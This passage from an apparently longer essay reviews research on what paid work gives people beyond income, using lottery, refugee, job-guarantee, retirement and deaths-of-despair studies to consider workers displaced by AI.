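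Lottery winners who keep working don't necessarily find their work meaningful. Even a winner who could afford to retire would give up her salary by doing so, and some people who don't much like their jobs will stay for the extra money. Others will stay out of habit, or because they would be embarrassed to tell the neighbours that they do nothing all day.

The best evidence that meaning plays a part comes from differences between winners. Arvey and colleagues asked winners how much they agreed with statements such as "Work should be considered central to life". Those who agreed more were more likely to have kept working, and this link was strongest among winners of large prizes, who could best afford to leave. However, the researchers asked after the win, in some cases 12 years later, so staying in work might well have led people to value it more, and leaving might have led them to value it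 less. Arvey and colleagues reply that other research found people's answers to such questions fairly stable over many years.

The type of job also matters. In Kaplan's later research, professionals, managers and skilled tradespeople were the most likely to stay, and labourers, machine operators and sales workers the most likely to leave. This would fit with people staying for interesting work, but professionals and managers also tend to have higher salaries to lose.

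### What people say they would take to leave

Pollsters can ask people about much larger sums than most lotteries pay. When Gallup asked American workers what they would do if they won $10 million, two-thirds said they would keep working and 31% said they would stop. In three earlier polls, all taken before the 2008–2009 recession, 39% to 44% had said they would stop.

In Jacobs's four-country survey, which the organisation More in Common carried out, most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. This looks like the opposite of the answer people give when they imagine winning $10 million. But those people can picture keeping their salary as well, whereas Jacobs asked how much guaranteed income would persuade people to leave work. His question therefore comes closer to measuring the value of the job itself.

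The price was fairly low. Among workers who mainly valued their job for pay and benefits, the median person would leave for 70% of their salary. Among those who mainly valued the work itself, the median was 80%. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and other differences, the gap between the two groups fell to about 2 percentage points, or 5 to 6 when he accounted for people who refused every offer. People's stated reasons for valuing their job are therefore a poor guide to how much money it would take for them to leave.

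The more important finding for AI is that a fifth of workers refused every offer. Nearly a quarter of those who valued the work for its own sake refused, but refusal was common at every income level, at 21% of people on low incomes, 18% on middle incomes and 22% on high incomes. It was slightly less common in manual jobs (17%) than in office jobs (21%). The offers stopped at 120% of salary, so some of these workers might have left their jobs for double. But no realistic scheme for supporting displaced workers would pay them double, and few would pay even the full salary.

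Jacobs also asked what people would do if they got a guaranteed income but could no longer do their current job. Those who were attached to their work for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something else resembling work. If they followed through, some of the people with the most to lose would also be the most likely to find a replacement. But people can easily overestimate how much they would volunteer.

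### Paying refugees with and without work

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the value of work in the camps in Bangladesh where hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live. They cannot legally take formal jobs there. Only 11% of participants had worked in the previous month, and 78% met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire.

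The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- In the control group, people received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey.
- In the cash group, they received 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for answering the same survey.
- In the work group, they received 150 taka a day for a job that took up three days a week on average, so they earned about as much as the cash group.

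Workers walked around the block four times a day and ticked pictures on a sheet to record what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organisations would use the information to improve their services. The pay was 450 taka, more than twice the average refugee's savings.

The 745 participants answered questions about depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, control over their lives and how stable their lives felt. On an index of all seven, the work group scored 0.21 units higher than the control group. The cash group scored only 0.06 higher, which could be due to chance. Work reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, at the start of the study, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had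 not.

People in the work group might have given cheerful answers to please the researchers who had hired them. But they also did better than the cash group on tests of memory and arithmetic, where wanting to please doesn't help. Life satisfaction was the exception, rising significantly in both groups. This fits the Swedish results, in which money improved people's ratings of their lives more than their mood.

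The effects seem to have differed between men and women. Men became much less depressed with work and slightly more depressed with only cash, while women became somewhat less depressed with either. The researchers also asked participants to rank themselves against the most valued member of their family. Men ranked themselves higher with work and lower with cash, while women ranked themselves higher with either. Hussam and colleagues suggest that men in this conservative community expect to be the breadwinner and may have seen the cash as a handout. The researchers call the difference between the sexes suggestive. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and all of them had their husbands' permission to take part.

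This ranking is the closest the experiment came to measuring meaning, because it reflects whether people feel that they matter to someone. It was also the only strongly supported explanation of why the work helped. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the work helped by giving people company or a purpose shared with their community. Getting a calendar of working days in advance, rather than learning the schedule week by week, made no difference to workers' wellbeing. The experiment therefore gives little support to much of Jahoda's list of latent benefits, except for status, mainly within the family. The test of routine was weak, though, because even the workers without a calendar had a job to get up for.

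After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. Between 66% and 70% were willing to work for nothing, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Most of these people then turned down an offer of up to 200 taka to answer a short survey instead. Nearly everyone who agreed to the extra week completed the work.

They might have hoped this would lead to a paid job later. To test this, the researchers had given half of the participants a certificate to show future employers, but the certificate did not improve their wellbeing. Six weeks after the experiment, former workers were also no more likely than the cash group to have a job or to expect one.

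This is the strongest evidence that a job can be good for people in ways that the same amount of money is not. It is less clear how much of it applies to a translator in a rich country. The refugees had very little to do and few ways to be useful, while Denise's town has plenty of clubs, evening classes and campaigns to save swimming pools. The job was also part-time, fairly pleasant and new to them. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the size of the effect to other places and kinds of work. Giving work to people who have none may also not be the exact reverse of taking it from people who have done it for decades.

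The experiment can't settle the argument between Jahoda and Fryer either, because eight weeks of cash is not a secure income. Trials of guaranteed income last longer, but Chan and colleagues left them out of their review because the participants generally do not fit the description of "not working or not needing to work". These trials can show whether extra money helps people who mostly still need a wage, but not whether people do well on a full income with no job.

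### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

In October 2020, the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl, which includes the Marienthal of Jahoda's study, began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident. The jobs were voluntary and tailored to each person. For *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2022) paired similar participants and drew lots to decide who in each pair would start first, using those still waiting as the comparison group. Kasy and Lehner also compared the town with a weighted combination of similar towns, and its participants with unemployed people elsewhere.

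In the latest version of the evaluation, Kasy and Lehner (2025) report that the programme improved participants' economic and non-economic wellbeing but not their physical health. Long-term unemployment in the town fell substantially, with no sign that the programme caused other people to lose their jobs.

Participants gained financially as well as in other ways, so the pilot, unlike the refugee experiment, cannot separate the value of the work from the value of the wage. Kasy and Lehner also found that people still waiting for their job already reported better wellbeing, higher status and more social inclusion than similar unemployed people in other towns. They did not yet have new colleagues or a timetable, so the improvement must have come from the prospect of the job. This supports Fryer's view that people need to be able to count on the future, but it also fits the idea that people feel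 better once their town has told them it has a use for them.

The jobs were voluntary, so the results apply to people who wanted one. A similar offer might do little for a displaced professional who thinks the town invented the job to keep her busy.

### How winning money differs from losing a job

If Denise had won the lottery instead of losing her work to AI, and the prize paid exactly her old salary until she drew her pension, her income would be no different. As a winner, though, she could take a month off, find that she missed the hospital and go back. She could drop the Thursday deadlines and keep the leaflets she likes writing. If she left for good, her colleagues would envy her, and nobody would think the hospital had no use for her. Her skills would still be worth something if the money ran out.

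If Denise were displaced, she would have none of these options and would depend on the hospital to keep paying her. In this respect she would be worse off than a lottery winner with the money in the bank.

Lottery studies therefore probably overstate how good life without the need to work would be for people who lose their jobs to AI but keep their full pay. They also provide little evidence about life without any work, because most winners in them kept their jobs or were close to retirement. Comparing the winners who quit with those who stayed would not solve this problem, since people who expect to enjoy their freedom are more likely to quit.

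The lottery results count against the view that unearned money is bad for people. Swedish winners were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, with no sign that their mental health had suffered. If displaced workers on a secure income became unhappy, the loss of the job and the way it happened would be more likely causes than the income.

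## Why many retirees do well without work

Like unemployed people, retirees have no wage, colleagues or work schedule, yet most of them do well. Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. Americans over 60 rate their lives about as highly as the average American, even though their health and incomes have usually declined. Much of the harm of unemployment must therefore come from something other than having no job. Whether displaced workers could avoid that harm depends on what protects retirees.

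### Whether retirement reduces purpose

Simple comparisons suggest that retirees lose some of their purpose. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) found that among 558 people in Hawaii, fully retired people reported less purpose than people still at work, while partly retired people did not. But some people retire because they are ill, grieving or already losing interest in what they do. Any of these could lower their sense of purpose even if retirement had no effect on it.

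*The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) used American pension rules to get around this problem. Americans can draw a reduced Social Security pension from the age of 62, and a full one from between 65 and 67, depending on their year of birth. People can't choose when they reach these ages, so researchers can use the ages as an instrument for retirement if they allow for the gradual changes that come with ageing.

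The study followed 8,113 older Americans, who answered the same questions every four years between 2006 and 2016. They rated seven statements about purpose, such as "My daily activities often seem trivial and unimportant to me", from 1 to 6. The estimated effect of retirement changed completely with the method:

| Method | What it compares | Effect on purpose in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
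| Simple comparison | Retirees and workers, allowing for age | −0.21 |
| Changes within people | The same people before and after they retire | −0.08 |
| Pension ages as an instrument | The same people, counting only retirement that the pension ages prompted | +0.32 |

The second method, following the same people, removes the influence of fixed traits such as personality, but not of events that happen around the time of retirement. A woman whose husband dies may lose her sense of purpose and leave her job in the same year, and her loss of purpose would then look like an effect of retirement. The third method avoids this problem because bereavements do not cluster at pension ages.

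An increase of 0.32 standard deviations is about 0.3 points on the scale from 1 to 6. The 95% range is 0.07 to 0.57 standard deviations, so the true effect could be almost nothing or quite large. The increase was 0.37 in the first four years of retirement and 0.20 in the next four, and the 0.20 could have been due to chance.

The share of people who were retired jumped by 17 percentage points at 62 and by another 10 at the full pension age. Like any instrumental-variable estimate, this one describes only the people who retired because they reached one of those ages.

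Yemiscigil and colleagues compared the jump in retirement at 62 between groups to find out who responded to the rule. Among college graduates it was 36% smaller than in the whole sample, or about 11 points instead of 17. It was 48% smaller among people with above-median earnings and 44% smaller among people who had been very satisfied with their jobs. Those who retire at 62 because they can are therefore more likely than average to be leaving poorly paid work they don't enjoy. The researchers infer that these are the people who gain purpose, but they did not estimate the effect separately for people with good and bad jobs. People who retired at the full pension age had much the same jobs and earnings as everyone else.

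Reaching a pension age may also affect purpose even without a change in whether someone works. Someone who keeps working after 62 may feel freer because she could now stop, and someone who retired at 60 now has a pension. The results for the two pension ages were consistent, which is reassuring, but this problem could affect both.

Yemiscigil and colleagues also excluded anyone who reported being unemployed, disabled or otherwise out of the labour force in any survey. Their finding therefore applies to people who go straight from a job to a pension. It suggests people with secure incomes can gain purpose by leaving jobs they dislike, which is encouraging if AI takes over that kind of work. It is much less informative about someone like Denise, who liked writing her leaflets.

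### Depression, memory and death

Other studies that use pension ages mostly find that retirement slightly improves mental health or has no effect on it. Maddock, Simmons and colleagues (2026), in *Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health*, followed 10,698 people in 20 countries, nearly all of them European, from work into retirement. Retiring at the official age reduced depressive symptoms by 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 12. A separate analysis suggested that symptoms fell for about two years after retirement and then began to rise, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers looked for a turning point after six years instead of two.

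Among earlier studies with the same kind of instrument, some found better mental health after retirement, while one that relied on doctors' diagnoses and another that included only men found no effect. Settels and Böckerman (2025), in *Impact of Retirement on Quality of Life*, point out that studies that deal more thoroughly with reverse causation tend to find that retirement improves wellbeing, while weaker studies often find that it does harm. Studies with better methods also find a weaker link between unemployment and poor health, but they do not find that unemployment improves health.

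The effects on thinking and memory are less favourable. Chan and colleagues describe a study by Rohwedder and Willis, which found that early retirement substantially reduces cognitive ability. The study compared countries that differ in more than their retirement policies, but later studies within the United States and Britain confirmed the result. The decline seems to be worse for men. A person could be happier after retiring and still lose some mental sharpness, which a survey of life satisfaction would not measure.

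Retirement may also slightly increase the risk of death, at least for men. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found in 2018 that deaths among American men rise by about 2% just after they turn 62, the same age Yemiscigil and colleagues used. Only a minority retire at that age, so the increase among those who do could be several times larger. That would still be far below the roughly 80% increase among Danish men in the year their workplaces closed.

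### Typical paths, and people forced to retire

Averages can hide people who do badly. Chan and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Mo Wang that sorted retirees by how their wellbeing changed over time. About 70% stayed much the same, about 25% got worse at first and then recovered, and about 5% improved, often after leaving stressful jobs. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell and stayed low. However, his samples included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so they excluded anyone who declined and died sooner.

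Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to stop working, for example by illness, a layoff or the need to care for a relative. According to Chan and colleagues, these retirees' wellbeing falls much as it does among unemployed people. *Involuntary Retirement and Depression Among Adults* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combined eight articles and found that people forced to retire were 31% more likely to become depressed than people who were still working.

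Some of the gap between forced and voluntary retirees is probably due to the illness or layoff that ended the career rather than the lack of choice. But voluntary retirees still do better in studies that control for health and income. If so many people are forced out and suffer for it, it is perhaps surprising that Wang found no group in lasting decline. Many of those forced out may have been among the 25% who recovered.

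### Retiring from unemployment

When a long-term unemployed person retires, her daily life changes very little, because she already had no job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) used this in *Changing Identity* to isolate the effect of being officially retired. They followed 696 long-term unemployed Germans and about 2,100 employed ones into retirement. Average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 out of 10 among the unemployed and stayed at 7.2 among the employed. Of the unemployed, 43% gave a higher rating than the year before, but 27% gave a lower one.

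Their household incomes also rose by about 6% on average, but the improvement in life satisfaction remained after the researchers allowed for income and health. Unemployed men with no earlier history of unemployment gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job. Women with the same history gained almost nothing. *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, puts the gain at nearly 0.7 points for a typical man who had been actively looking for work. By comparison, getting married raises life satisfaction by about 0.2 points.

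Hetschko and colleagues attribute the improvement to the norm to work, the social expectation that an able adult of working age should have a job. A man who is unemployed at 59 fails to meet this norm, but it no longer applies to him once he retires at 61. The larger gain among jobseekers fits this explanation, but they may also have been relieved to stop writing applications. Fryer could also argue that a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit, so people can plan again.

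van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2022), in *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, separated the norm from the pension by studying men who had not retired. They followed unemployed men aged 50 to 62 in ten European countries, each of which has an age at which people can first draw an early pension. The men in the study had no pension income, but once they passed that age, more and more men of their own age were retired. The researchers compared them with unemployed men who had not yet reached their own early pension age.

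The share of men with signs of depression fell by 15 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. (Chan and colleagues give this as a 23% decrease, which is a different quantity.) The improvement grew over the following years as more of their peers retired, and the unemployed men increasingly described themselves as retired too. Women, employed men and disabled men did not improve, which fits a norm that most affects men who are able to work. Further tests found little sign that more generous benefits, an approaching pension or more company during the day explained the results.

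A fall of 23 percentage points in depression is hard to believe, because it would more than close the gap between unemployed and employed men, which was only about 20 points at age 50. But two studies using different methods both found that men without jobs feel better once people stop expecting them to work. Neither measured purpose, so they can't show whether the men's sense of purpose also improved.

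### When other people are out of work too

If the norm to work causes part of the harm, unemployment should hurt less where it is common, and in Britain it does. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which unemployment harmed people less when their partner, other adults in the household, or others of the same sex in the region were also out of work. Howley and Knight (2016), in *The externality cost of neighbour's at work*, found the same pattern in neighbourhoods.

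Some studies of larger areas find the opposite. In *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed*, Hajdu and Hajdu (2023) used eight rounds of a European survey and found that the gap in satisfaction between people with and without jobs was wider when regional unemployment was higher. Contexts' *Unemployment and Well-Being* reports a similar result from 95 countries.

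High unemployment probably makes being out of work less embarrassing, but it also makes finding a job harder. Having unemployed neighbours may mainly reduce the embarrassment, while a regional slump may mainly reduce the chance of finding work. Hajdu and Hajdu conclude that the unemployment rate is a poor measure of the social norm to work, and that unemployed people may still be more satisfied where that norm is weak.

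Researchers have also measured the norm more directly, with mixed results. Howley and Knight describe a study in which Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured it by the share of voters who favoured cutting unemployment benefits. Unemployed people were less satisfied where that share was higher. Another study measured the norm with survey questions about the work ethic and found that a strong norm lowered the wellbeing of retirees and of disabled men without jobs, but not of the unemployed. Retirement may therefore not protect people from the norm everywhere.

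If AI displaced large numbers of workers, both effects would apply. Poor job prospects would matter less to displaced workers with a secure income, so they might benefit more than today's unemployed from having many others in the same position.

### Choice, substitutes and social expectations

Chan and colleagues give three reasons for the contrast between retirees and the unemployed. Retirees usually choose to stop working, they can replace what the job gave them with other activities, and they live in societies that accept their not working and protect them from poverty.

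Evidence that choice matters also comes from outside retirement. In one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, even compared with those who would rather have been at home but worked because they needed the money.

However, many of the unemployed Germans had no choice about retiring, because people on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. Average life satisfaction still rose. Hetschko and colleagues included only people who did not intend to work again, so the retirees may have accepted a change they had not chosen, and that acceptance may be enough to raise life satisfaction.

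Volunteering is the best-studied substitute for work. Among older adults, volunteers tend to have higher life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose and better physical and cognitive health. An hour a week seems enough to make a difference, and more than two hours adds little. The benefits are larger for people who feel appreciated. But healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may not cause all of the difference.

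Other activities can help too. Using the same survey as Yemiscigil and colleagues, Lewis and Hill found in *Does being active mean being purposeful in older adulthood* that older Americans reported more purpose when they were more active in their leisure time. Settels and Böckerman found that retirement went better for people who became more involved with their friends and family as they retired. Occasionally looking after grandchildren is linked to better mental health, but raising them full-time can be a strain, especially for grandfathers.

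The Germans' life satisfaction rose even though their routine hardly changed, so people do not always need a substitute activity to feel better about their lives. But they may well need one to have a sense of purpose.

Governments can also supply substitute jobs, as the Gulf states have done on a large scale. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60% of working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Across Arab countries, public-sector employees are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. But their jobs have tended to be better paid, more secure and less demanding, so this doesn't show that people thrive in any job the state gives them.

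The Gulf states also show the risk of depending on a single provider. Many young citizens preferred to stay unemployed until a government job came up. When oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private companies, but those companies paid less than people were used to. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to public objections with repression. Financially dependent spouses face a similar risk. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%.

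Chan and colleagues therefore count lasting independence as part of choice. A displaced worker who relied entirely on income from the government or a fund paid for by an AI company might be content for years but still have little power to object if the terms changed.

The three factors are a plausible summary of the research, but Chan and colleagues do not estimate how much each contributes. That is difficult to do because the typical retiree has all three.

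### What carries over to a displaced 30-year-old

The evidence on the norm to work suggests that a younger worker would fare worse than Denise, who is 54, even on the same terms. Suppose the hospital that replaced her also replaced Karim, who is 30, and offered him the same deal of full pay until he draws his pension. Within ten years, many of Denise's friends will have retired, and few people will ask her what she does for a living. Karim would wait more than thirty years for that. Until then, most of his friends would be at work all day, and he would have to explain to people he met why he wasn't.

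People may not need an unbroken record of work to enjoy retirement. Hetschko and colleagues found that, after allowing for income and health, unemployed people who retired returned to the life satisfaction they had reported before losing their jobs. But most were around 60 and had worked for many years, so their experience can't show how someone would feel after stopping work at 30 or never working at all.

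The benefits of retirement may also be too short-lived to help Karim much. The improvement in depression seems to fade after a few years, and it is uncertain whether the gain in purpose lasts beyond four. Relief at leaving a tiring job can make the first years of retirement easier, but Karim would have 35 years to fill before he reached pension age. An hour of volunteering a week might be enough for a retiree who feels she has done her share, but it seems unlikely to be enough for him.

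There is less evidence on young people without work, but one programme suggests that they benefit from organised work. During the Great Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps gave unemployed young American men jobs in environmental conservation. Chan and colleagues report that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%, but did not affect their wages in the short run. The men later worked when their labour was still in demand, so the higher earnings might not carry over to a world with little paid work.

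A government could try to give displaced workers a status like retirement, so that nobody expected them to look for a job. But according to VoxEU's summary, the German results shouldn't be read as a case for forcing unemployed people to retire, because they benefit only if they accept that they no longer belong among people who are supposed to work. Many 61-year-olds are ready to accept that, but a 30-year-old who still wants a career probably isn't, and an official status would not change his mind.

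## Deaths of despair and the loss of jobs

When a large employer closes, it also affects people who never worked there. Shops lose customers, young people leave, and the town may lose what it was known for. Karim, displaced at 30 on full pay, would at least live among people with jobs. In parts of the United States, whole communities have lost their main source of work, and the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton think this has contributed to hundreds of thousands of early deaths.

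### Case and Deaton's account

In 2015 Case and Deaton reported that the death rate among non-Hispanic white Americans aged 45 to 54 had risen since 1999. Before then, the rate had fallen almost without interruption for a century, and it was still falling in France, Britain and Sweden. Ruhm (2021), in *Living and Dying in America*, reviews the book that followed, *Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism*. By Case and Deaton's estimate, about 600,000 fewer of these middle-aged Americans would have died by 2017 if the rate had kept falling by 2% a year.

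The increase was concentrated among people without a bachelor's degree. Drug overdoses, suicide and alcohol-related liver disease played a large part in it, and Case and Deaton called these "deaths of despair". Calling an accidental overdose a death of despair implies that unhappiness caused it, rather than bad luck or a dangerous drug. Ruhm avoids the term for that reason.

In their account, over several decades employers offered fewer secure, well-paid jobs to people without degrees. Men with poor prospects became less likely to marry and to stay married. Unions shrank along with the industries they had organised, and fewer people went to church. Working-class people therefore lost much of what had given their lives structure, standing and meaning. Some turned to drugs or drink, and suicides increased.

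Researchers have measured the first and last steps of this account well. The gap in earnings between graduates and everyone else has grown dramatically since the late 1970s, graduates divorce less often, and death certificates record causes of death. Case and Deaton also show that pain and severe mental distress became more common among white people without degrees. Autor, Dorn and Hanson provide separate support for the link from jobs to marriage in *When Work Disappears*, which connects the decline of manufacturing to changes in marriage and fertility. But the loss of meaning is an inference from the trends before and after it. Ruhm finds the evidence for the separate steps convincing to varying degrees, but thinks the links between them are sometimes missing.

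Case and Deaton attribute deaths of despair to disadvantages that build up slowly over a lifetime, rather than to a sudden loss of income. Poverty did not rise and fall with these deaths, and the trend in deaths barely changed during the recession of 2007 to 2009. Their theory is hard to test because almost any delay between the loss of jobs and the deaths would fit it.

Job loss also does not easily explain the racial difference in these deaths. Black Americans lost factory jobs too, often earlier, but their death rate from drugs, suicide and liver disease did not rise in the years before 2014. Case and Deaton reply that black communities had gone through something similar in the 1980s, when work left the inner cities and crack cocaine arrived. Ruhm still considers the racial difference and the timing of the deaths serious challenges to their account.

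### Import competition and car plants

Natural experiments can test whether losing jobs raises death rates, though they can't show what people felt in between. *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2018) uses a change in American tariff law as such an experiment. In the 1990s Chinese goods entered the United States at low tariffs, but only because the president and Congress renewed them every year. Without renewal, tariffs would have jumped to rates set in 1930. In October 2000 Congress made the low rates permanent, so companies could move production to China without that risk, and American factories faced more competition.

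The tariff increase that Congress ruled out averaged 30 percentage points, but it varied widely between industries, so some counties were much more exposed than others. Because the high rates dated from 1930, they could not reflect a county's recent troubles. Pierce and Schott compared more and less exposed counties from 1990 to 2013, adjusting for differences in income, education and the share of jobs in manufacturing.

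Overdose deaths followed similar trends in these counties until 2000 and then diverged. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure had 2 to 3 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people than one at the 25th, compared with an average rate of 5 in 2000. The increase was mainly among working-age white people. In the published version, Pierce and Schott add that the job market worsened at the same time and more people claimed disability insurance.

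Pierce and Schott found that exposure to trade had little effect on suicide or alcohol-related liver disease. An earlier draft of their paper had reported more suicides and fewer fatal heart attacks in the exposed counties, so their evidence on suicide seems to depend on how they did the analysis. Autor and colleagues linked trade to more deaths among men from drug and alcohol poisoning, but also from HIV/AIDS and homicide, which don't obviously result from despair.

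Car plant closures provide a simpler test because they often come with little warning and for reasons unrelated to the plants' productivity. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, compared 29 manufacturing counties where a local assembly plant closed between 2002 and 2009 with 83 where the plants stayed open. The two groups had similar trends in opioid overdose deaths before the closures. Five years after a closure, the death rate among working-age adults was 8.6 per 100,000 higher than it would otherwise have been, an increase of about 85%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 14.6.

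Young white men were the worst affected, with 20.1 additional deaths per 100,000. In counties with less manufacturing, the estimated effect was much smaller and could be due to chance. Venkataramani and colleagues can't tell how much of the harm came from job loss itself. A closure could also upset the plans of a teenager who had never worked at the plant but had always expected to follow his father there.

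Neither study shows that lost jobs caused most of the national increase. The 112 counties in the car plant study had only 3.4% of the country's opioid deaths, so the closures there directly explain very little of the total. The tariff study measures how much more deaths rose in exposed counties than in others, so it leaves out any increase they all shared. Its estimate of 2 to 3 additional deaths per 100,000 is large compared with the rate in 2000, but small compared with the national overdose rate of 31.3 per 100,000 in 2023.

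### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Robots are a closer comparison to AI than imports are, because they replace workers without moving the work elsewhere. O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022), in *Death by Robots?*, studied the spread of robots through American industry from 1993 to 2007, using differences in automation that local conditions did not cause. Robots raised the overall death rate among men and women aged 45 to 54. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed, by amounts that varied with age and sex.

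According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths per 100,000 men in this age group and 4 more per 100,000 women. Penn LDI also reports a 12% increase in overdose deaths among all working-age adults, whereas Yale's press release on the same study describes the figure as 12% of the increase in those deaths. Either way, most of the increase must have had other causes.

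The effect on middle-aged men, particularly on deaths from suicide and overdose, was smaller in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These states also differ from others in many other ways, but this is what one would expect if part of the harm came from losing income and medical care.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared the United States with Germany in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*. For the United States, they used each area's mix of industries in 1970, and the number of robots those industries had adopted in nine European countries, to predict how many robots the area would get. This removes the influence of local events that might have affected both robot adoption and health.

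Between 2005 and 2011, a difference of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5%. People also reported 14.9% more days of poor mental health, but there was no clear change in suicide. The average area gained only 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies an increase of about 3% in drug and alcohol deaths. These percentages should be read with caution because the average death rate in the paper is more than ten times the 2024 national rate for drugs and alcohol combined. The researchers may have counted a much broader set of deaths.

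Robots also made American workplaces safer. The same difference of 1.34 robots reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16%. A harm assessment that counted only deaths in the surrounding area would miss this benefit.

Germany had more robots per worker than the United States, yet Gihleb and colleagues found no clear harm there. They followed 6,228 people between 1994 and 2016 and compared each person's answers as robots spread through the industry they had started in. Disability became slightly less common, and satisfaction with work and life did not change detectably. The researchers think this is because robots caused few disruptive job losses. Manufacturers retrained many of their workers, and the shift from factories to services came mostly from young people entering different jobs.

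If Gihleb and colleagues are right, the harm in the United States came from the way people lost work, not from the robots themselves. But the study measured deaths across whole areas in the United States and individuals' survey answers in Germany, so it did not test the same outcomes in both countries. They also cite earlier research on similar German data that did find worse mental health where robots spread.

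### Why death rates can fall in a recession

In the United States, Canada and several European countries, death rates tend to fall during recessions, when far more people than usual are out of work. If losing jobs raises death rates, they should rise instead.

Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, try to explain this, beginning with NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. They compared American areas that made goods with high tariffs that Mexico was good at exporting with areas that had just as many factory jobs but made other goods. Over the next 15 years, the agreement raised the annual death rate by 0.68% in an area with average exposure to Mexican competition. The increase was largest among working-age men, who also lost the most jobs. Finkelstein and colleagues roughly calculated that the cost of these deaths exceeded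 an earlier estimate of the country's total gains from the agreement through wages and prices.

Most major causes of death contributed to the increase, including deaths of despair. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trade shocks and rising deaths* (2025) summarises a study of NAFTA that found otherwise for deaths of despair, which did not rise as a group, although deaths from infectious disease, cancer, heart disease and suicide did. In the same areas, income, employment, house prices and health insurance coverage all fell, and public assistance did not make up for the losses. Some people who died of cancer after losing their insurance may have died because they could not get medical care, regardless of how they felt about their lives.

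Finkelstein and colleagues compared how NAFTA and Chinese imports affected death rates with how recessions did. The death rate rose by about 1.5% when trade reduced the share of adults with jobs by one percentage point, but fell by about 0.5% when a recession caused the same reduction. Trade destroys mostly factory jobs, whereas recessions also destroy many other kinds. Within the recession of 2007 to 2009, losses of factory jobs raised local death rates, while losses of other jobs lowered them.

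The reason is unclear, and Finkelstein and colleagues only speculate about it. Less traffic and cleaner air might save lives in a general slump, and people who lose jobs in shops or offices may find new ones more easily. The result does not contradict the findings on Danish and Pennsylvanian men who lost their jobs. An area's death rate includes everyone who lives there, so a small benefit to all of them can outweigh serious harm to a few.

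### Whether poor mental health explains the deaths

Even where lost jobs raised death rates, despair may not have been the reason. *"Despair" and Death in the United States* (Ruhm, 2024) tested this with a large telephone survey that asks Americans on how many of the past 30 days their mental health was not good. The average rose from 2.84 days in 1993 to 4.34 in 2019. Ruhm estimated how death rates changed in states where mental health worsened more than elsewhere, then used that estimate to calculate how many people would have died in 2019 if mental health had stayed at its 1999 level.

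Among white Americans aged 25 to 54, the death rate in 2019 was 243.4 per 100,000. If the trend from 1980 to 1999 had continued, it would have been 171.9, so the excess was 71.5. With mental health at its 1999 level, the rate would have been lower by 11.7 to 20.9, depending on how Ruhm counted the bad days. As a share of the excess, that is:

11.7 ÷ 71.5 ≈ 16%

20.9 ÷ 71.5 ≈ 29%

Among those who never went to college, the group at the centre of Case and Deaton's account, worsening mental health explained only 9 to 15%. That figure is less certain because early death records did not include education, so for those years Ruhm used the trend among white people of the same age at all levels of education.

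Very little of the effect came through the causes of death that Case and Deaton chose, which were drugs, suicide and alcohol. Worsening mental health acting through those causes accounted for 2 to 6% of the excess deaths among white people aged 25 to 54, almost all of it from drugs. Worsening mental health acting through heart disease and cancer accounted for 3 to 6%. Suicide rates barely changed when a state's mental health changed. Ruhm suggests that a better list of deaths of despair would leave out suicide and include heart disease, lung disease, homicide and perhaps cancer.

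When mental health worsened by a given amount, the death rate rose about four times as much among white Americans aged 25 to 54 as among black Americans of the same age. Ruhm mentions extended families and black churches as possible reasons but did not test them. They would fit the part of Case and Deaton's account about how communities support people.

The estimates are imprecise because they rely on state averages. They would be too high if rising deaths also made people more distressed, and could be too low if the survey question misses much of what Case and Deaton mean by despair. A man who drinks because he thinks nothing he does matters, for example, might not report poor mental health. Ruhm's study is good evidence that worsening mental health was not the main cause of the excess deaths, but it is much weaker evidence about lost meaning, because the survey had no question about it.

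### Drug supply and smoking

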